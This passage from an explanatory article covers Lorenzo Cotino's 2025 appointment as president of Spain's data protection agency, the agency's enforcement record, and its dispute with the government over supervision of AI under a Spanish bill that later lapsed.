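The parties' questions were friendly. EH Bildu and Junts, the Basque and Catalan pro-independence groups, asked how regional authorities could take part in the European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate. Cotino promised to study Germany's approach, as Bavaria's authority was handling the case of Worldcoin, a company that scans irises. Junts also asked about disagreements between regulators, and he replied that these can be useful because one authority may find a better answer that the others can copy. The Socialists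 asked about children and AI. The PP asked about nuisance calls and whether Spain had created its AI supervisor, AESIA, too early. He defended the early start but said that AESIA perhaps needed legal guarantees of independence like those for data protection, since it too would deal with fundamental rights.

Flores used his time to attack the 2021 pact. Cotino declined to give an opinion on it, but praised Cardona, Martínez and Adsuara and joked that, for a stitch-up, the choices had not been bad. The joke misses the court's objection, which was that the other candidates had not had a fair chance, however good the favourites were.

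Pérez Bes got the most pointed question about independence. María Jesús Moro, for the PP, asked whether the agency would be able to restrain governments of any party, and mentioned a decree that makes hotels collect so much information on guests that critics called it Big Brother. He promised very little in reply. He said the agency should be consulted before the government issues rules affecting personal data, which the statute already requires, and should help the public understand those rules.

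### The same vote, twice

The committee voted on the two men as a pair. In the first vote, 19 deputies voted in favour, none voted against and 14 abstained, but the proposal needed 23 votes to pass. The count was the same in the second vote, but the threshold had fallen to 19, so the proposal passed.

The chair called the second threshold a simple majority, which normally means more votes for than against. The AEPD more accurately called the result an absolute majority. The two thresholds imply a committee of 37 members, and 19 is just over half of that.

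The official record gives only the vote totals. Flores had praised both candidates but announced that Vox would not vote, in protest at the other parties' refusal to talk to it. This probably explains the four missing votes. Most of the abstentions probably came from the PP. Moro had also praised the candidates but insisted that nobody had negotiated with her party.

Six days later the government appointed Cotino as president by *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (BOE, 2025) and Pérez Bes as deputy by a separate decree.

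### How far the procedure secured independence

The procedure did more to protect the post from a deal between the two main parties than from the government. Neither Cotino nor Pérez Bes was one of the candidates in the 2021 pact, and if Moro was right that nobody had approached the PP, the parties made no new pact. Cotino also had to compete with other specialists before a committee that included people from outside the government.

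That committee is only weak evidence that the selection was fair. The 2021 committee also included a Supreme Court judge and respected experts, and the court still found the competition a sham. By statute, the secretary of state for justice chairs the committee, a senior official of the ministry of the presidency has another seat, and the justice ministry proposes the judge. These rules would give considerable influence to a government that wanted a particular candidate.

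Because there was only one name for each post, the deputies could only vote yes or no, and because they voted on both posts together, they could not accept one man and reject the other. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the court had required a single name, and that requirement gives the expert committee's choice more weight. With three names for each post, as in 2022, the parties could have picked the two people they had already agreed on.

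Critics have a better case about the majority required. Galan had reported that the appointment would need a qualified majority to ensure broad consensus, but in the end it didn't need one. Requiring votes from at least two groups adds little, because the partners in a coalition government can meet that condition. However, a strict three-fifths rule would have given the PP an effective veto in this committee once Vox had refused to vote. The two largest parties would then have had to negotiate, and their 2021 negotiations had ended with each side getting one post.

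Neither majority would have solved the problem of delay. The statute now requires the ministry to open a competition two months before a president's term ends, but the outgoing president stays in office until a successor takes over, so a government can miss the deadline without leaving the post empty. Cotino's first term runs until February 2030, and unless he is renewed, the next competition is due to open by December 2029.

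## His record as president and the supervision of AI

Since 2025 the AEPD has tried to spend less effort on minor cases and to step in earlier on risky technology. It has also argued with the government over its share of AI supervision under a bill that lapsed when Spain called an early election for November 2026.

### A plan for choosing cases

Cotino launched the agency's 2025–2030 strategic plan in July 2025, within the six months allowed by statute. In a November 2025 talk, *Protección de datos en IA. Nuevos problemas a resolver* (Cotino Hueso, 2026), he said he began the plan by asking every unit for proposals, because he thought it wrong to arrive from outside and announce changes. The units sent more than 200. Over 500 people and organisations then answered a public consultation. The public version of the plan has about 45 to 50 objectives, each with specific actions.

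The plan's title translates as "Responsible innovation and the defence of dignity in the digital age". According to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2025*, its seven areas include technology inside the agency, innovation with safeguards, help with compliance, alliances with professionals, international influence and better administration. As part of the plan, organisations with a well-framed question of wider interest can now learn the agency's view before they face a possible sanction. The agency has also reviewed more than a hundred of its guides to identify obsolete ones, and in November 2025 it opened a "privacy laboratory" to work with researchers. In *Presentación de la Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología*, Cotino Hueso describes the agency's new academic journal as another product of the plan.

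Cotino and his deputy wrote in the annual report's prologue that the agency should concentrate on cases with a real effect on people and should anticipate risks instead of mostly reacting to complaints.

Complaints to the agency have grown much faster than its resources. According to apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims forces the AEPD to supervise* (2026), the agency received a record 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed fines of 48,108,765 euros. The 64% increase implies about 18,900 complaints in 2024, well below the figure of 24,000 a year that Cotino gave Congress in February 2025. He may have been extrapolating from recent months.

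In the November talk Cotino Hueso said that the agency rejects more than 90% of complaints as unfounded. The accounting and consulting firm BDO counts 325 cases that ended in fines in 2025, about one for every 95 complaints received. Twelve fines exceeded a million euros, and the largest was just over 10 million, so those twelve must make up more than 40% of the total amount fined. The other 313 average less than 90,000 euros. BDO also reports that average handling times rose by 45% for formal procedures and 55% for preliminary investigations.

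In an interview in El HuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026), Cotino said that Spain's lead in EU data protection sanctions might look like something to boast about, but he saw it as a reason to reflect. He was open to a new strategy that would stop "killing flies with cannon fire", and noted that the agency's tasks had grown while its resources had not. The lead must be in the number of fines, since Ireland's regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in a single 2023 decision, about 25 times Spain's total for 2025.

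The figures support his diagnosis, but the problem is hard to fix. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint and to investigate it as far as appropriate, and a case the agency considers minor may still matter to the person who complained. With nine in ten complaints already rejected, the agency can't save much effort by rejecting more. It would have to handle minor complaints with less work, or get more staff. In the annual report, the AEPD regrets that its requests for resources have not received the response it needs.

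### Who supervises AI in Spain

The agency already supervises a good deal of AI through the GDPR. Cotino Hueso argued in November 2025 that it has authority wherever an AI system processes personal data, regardless of what the new AI laws provide. For example, if a program rates a job candidate as unsuitable, that rating is personal data, even if the developers trained the program on anonymous records. The agency can then demand information, order the employer to stop or impose a fine. But the GDPR gives it no general power over a company that builds and sells a system without handling personal data itself, or over AI that runs a water network.

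The AI Act adds market surveillance, the kind of control that authorities already exercise over toys and machinery. A market surveillance authority can examine a system's technical documentation, order changes and take the system off the market. Each country must name at least one such authority. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, the country must choose either a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

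Spain's government approved a first draft of a law on this in March 2025 and a final bill in May 2026. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the government's presentation of the bill, calls AESIA the "arbiter" of the system. The government's case is that Spain needs no new network of supervisors because it can use the regulators it has:

- The AEPD would supervise banned systems, and others in areas such as migration and identification.
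- The Consejo General del Poder Judicial (CGPJ), the governing council of the judges, would supervise banned systems and those in the courts and law enforcement.
- The central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate would cover their parts of finance.
- AESIA would coordinate the others. In the draft that the AEPD examined, it was also the single contact point and watched over transparency duties for systems that are neither banned nor high-risk.

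The CGPJ had asked for its role in October 2024 in order to protect judicial independence, according to its text in the BOE (2026).

### The agency's objections

At his hearing in 2025, Cotino said that AESIA perhaps needed legal guarantees of independence. A year later his agency, the AEPD, was more worried about its own independence. It set out its position in report 0005/2026, a compulsory legal opinion on the draft law (AEPD, 2026).

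The AEPD first objected to the cost estimate of zero. The government assumed that regulators short of expertise could get technical help from AESIA by agreement. The AEPD replied that the AI Act requires each authority to have adequate staff and money, and that technical help would not cover complaints, inspections, incident records or public advice. It had estimated that it needed 3 million euros for a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts. The latest draft added tasks that would need another seven senior posts and 450,000 euros. The first request alone would have increased the agency's staff by about 15% from the 248 that Cotino had reported to Congress.

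Most of the other objections concern independence. The AEPD is legally an independent administrative authority, while AESIA is attached to the digital ministry. Under the draft, AESIA could take its own measures after serious incidents and review the other authorities' resources every year. It would also run the only channel for anonymous tips, so in practice it would decide which tips the AEPD received. The draft said that decisions of the joint coordinating body would not bind independent authorities. The AEPD welcomed this and wanted the same rule for AESIA's coordination measures.

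The most serious conflict was that the draft would have allowed part of the government to punish the regulator that checks the government's own systems. When police or immigration authorities plan to use certain high-risk biometric systems, the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to assess them in advance, as a "notified body". The draft let a directorate of the digital ministry supervise and sanction notified bodies.

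Other objections are weaker. AESIA's technical help to the AEPD was optional, and an offer of help does not by itself make a regulator dependent. The zero budget makes the offer a problem, because an authority that can't pay its own specialists can't realistically decline it.

The agency suggested that the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office supervise AI used to prevent and prosecute crime, since they already supervise the use of personal data for judicial purposes. This argument is stronger for courts and prosecutors than for the police, who use data long before any judge is involved. The government's final division of the work gives the supervision of AI in law enforcement to the CGPJ, which appears to follow at least part of the suggestion.

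### The bill's short life in Congress

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced on 26 May that the cabinet had approved the bill. Besides dividing up supervision, the bill provided for test environments for AI developers and an inventory of the AI systems the state administration uses in its procedures. The inventory would have met part of the DAIA network's 2019 demand that authorities disclose their use of AI, though the draft left out regional and local government.

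The AEPD examined a draft of an ordinary law, but the bill was for an organic law. The Constitution reserves organic laws for matters such as fundamental rights and requires an absolute majority in Congress to pass them. According to *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026), the bill went to the economy committee on 8 June, with amendments due by the end of the month.

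Cotino criticised it in the press that same week. In an interview in El HuffPost, *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026), he expressed concern that it did not involve the AEPD enough. El HuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) quotes him as saying that society must be vigilant. His statements, unlike the report, carry no legal weight. They are also in some tension with his agency's request to hand over the supervision of AI in criminal matters. The two positions are compatible if he wanted the AEPD to supervise a smaller area with more independence and money, but the government could fairly have answered that it had reduced the AEPD's role partly at the agency's own suggestion.

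The argument was still unresolved on 5 October, when the prime minister called an election for 29 November. Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, listed the AI bill among the laws that would not pass. It was one of 89 government bills still in progress when parliament dissolved, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The new parliament will debate it only if somebody presents it again.

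The AI Act still applies in Spain, since EU regulations need no national law to take effect, but fines under it may need one. The Act sets a ceiling of 35 million euros and leaves each country to write its own rules on penalties. The lapsed bill was meant to define the offences and maximum fines in Spanish law, so a company that AESIA fined today could argue that no Spanish statute defined its offence or the maximum fine. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) therefore probably oversimplified when it reported in September that AESIA had been able to fine companies up to 35 million euros since August 2025.

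The delay matters less for some high-risk systems. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reports that most of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026, including new transparency duties, but that the EU had postponed the protections against tools used in employment and migration.

### Biometrics and the Aena fine

Cotino's interest in innovation and his duty to enforce the law conflict most over biometrics. In summer 2025, at the agency's course at the Universidad Internacional Menéndez Pelayo, he said the agency was open to revising its criteria on biometric systems, according to Economist & Jurist's *Lorenzo Cotino, presidente de la AEPD*. The agency then set up a working group on biometrics in the workplace and began to update its guide, while the European Commission was proposing changes to the GDPR.

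In 2025 the agency fined the airport operator Aena slightly more than 10 million euros over its use of facial recognition for boarding, the largest fine of the year. According to BDO, the fine was based on Article 35 of the GDPR, which covers impact assessments. Before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must describe it, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them.

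An Article 35 case depends on this preparatory work, so the agency does not have to show that a passenger suffered harm, or that facial recognition at a boarding gate is always illegal. BDO sees the fine as a sign that the agency increasingly enforces design duties, not only those arising from security incidents. The fine also fits Cotino's academic argument for preventive duties, but it is an act of the agency, not a statement of his personal opinion.

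Cotino Hueso's view on policing has changed little since the article in which he preferred good regulation to a bad ban. He told El HuffPost that facial recognition was coming to Spain's public spaces and needed safeguards, though Spain would not go as far as China or the United States.

Under the AI Act, police may identify people in public in real time only if national law expressly allows it and sets detailed rules. Spain does not yet have such a law. The AEPD found that the draft law punished officers for acting without authorisation but contained no procedure for authorising them. It called this a blank reference and proposed either adding the procedure or removing the offences. The bill has since failed, so for now the EU's ban on real-time identification by police applies in Spain without exceptions.

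Cotino Hueso is just as strict about the monitoring of remote exams. In the November talk, he said that universities could not easily justify software that monitors students biometrically, because no specific law provides the basis and safeguards for it.

### Warnings before the system starts

In the autumn of 2026 the agency used a milder power, a formal warning that planned processing may break the GDPR. A warning carries no fine, and it reaches the organisation while changes are still easy to make.

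The first, on 23 September, went to a company that planned to use AI to analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them, for both recruitment and internal moves. The company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet switched it on. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the company must build in data protection from the start, assess the risks and, if they are high, complete an impact assessment before using the tool. It must also explain clearly to candidates and employees how the tool is used to evaluate them. The AI Act's protections for such tools had just been postponed, so the AEPD again relied on the GDPR, which Cotino had described to Congress as a "joker".

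Cotino Hueso had used almost the same example ten months earlier. He argued that if software picks five CVs out of sixty and a manager chooses among those five, the software has largely made the decision, even though a person formally takes it. He said the EU's Court of Justice had recently extended protection to decisions that rest substantially on automated processing. In 2019 he and the DAIA network had complained that Article 22 lacked this protection. He now asks for a trained supervisor who knows enough to question the result.

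In the same talk he said it would not be absurd, in some contexts, to require people to justify departing from a system's recommendation, as officials must when they contradict a technical report. The 2019 texts had also considered this requirement, but it would still encourage people simply to agree with the system.

On 6 October the agency warned two town councils about video surveillance projects. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would have let operators search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, even starting from a photograph. The AEPD (2026) told both councils that the availability of a technology does not justify its use. It said they must have a specific purpose, analyse whether the system is necessary and proportionate, and consider data protection when choosing and buying the equipment. The second warning covers a kind of sorting by appearance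 against which Cotino had considered people badly protected in 2022.

For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, the agency has so far issued only guidance. Its document of 18 February 2026 is for organisations. Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the organisation in charge must design and document where data flows, and work out who is legally responsible when an agent uses other companies' services. In October the agency advised individual users to set clear limits, give agents no permanent authorisations and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This advice is sensible, but it depends on users checking settings that many never open. The duties on organisations should protect more people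 if the agency enforces them.

Outside the EU, the agency runs the permanent secretariat of the Ibero-American data protection network. In 2025 it began promoting an update of the network's common standards.

### The agency's own AI and the question of training data

Cotino wants the agency to use AI as well as supervise it. He compared a public body without AI to a hospital that gives up electricity. The AEPD's *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* adopts an "IA first" principle, under which the agency uses AI wherever it can do so safely. It also sets procedures for approving each new use and handling incidents. The annex he described in November assessed more than 25 uses. According to its annual report, the AEPD was the first body in the Spanish public sector to publish such a policy. It has bought licences for its staff and begun acquiring its own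 servers, so that medium- and high-risk work, especially inspections, can stay in-house.

In its January 2026 summary of recommendations, the AEPD (2026) says that applications should show staff when they are dealing with AI and when human review is compulsory, and that critical systems should be isolated from the internet. The agency is also exploring automated supervision in areas it could inspect on its own initiative, which may be the only way to cope with 30,000 complaints a year. But in 2019 the DAIA network wanted authorities to disclose practices such as choosing whom to inspect by algorithm, and a company cannot learn from a general policy why a program selected it.

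Cotino told a privacy conference in Madrid in May 2026 that AI requires more human control, but that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). In an earlier talk, he gave the example of deepfakes, which people can hardly detect without software.

At the same conference he asked the EU for clear rules on using personal data to train AI. Google, which has an obvious interest in the subject, was one of the organisers' partners, according to ECIJA's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). Clear rules could be strict or permissive, however, and Cotino has not shown much deference to the industry's owners. He said in El HuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino, presidente de la AEPD, sobre los 'tecnoligarcas'* (2026) that the "tech oligarchs" were not the best people to talk about freedom.

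He explained his reasons more clearly in the November talk. Public bodies usually have no law that lets them train AI on their own records, and Cotino Hueso thinks parliament should pass one, with safeguards, if it really wants innovation. A council may also buy a simple CV filter without realising that the supplier keeps candidates' data to train its model, which he considers unacceptable without a proper legal basis. He was cautious about the Commission's plan to revise the definition of personal data. He said it might bring legal certainty, but any data outside the new definition would lose all GDPR protection.
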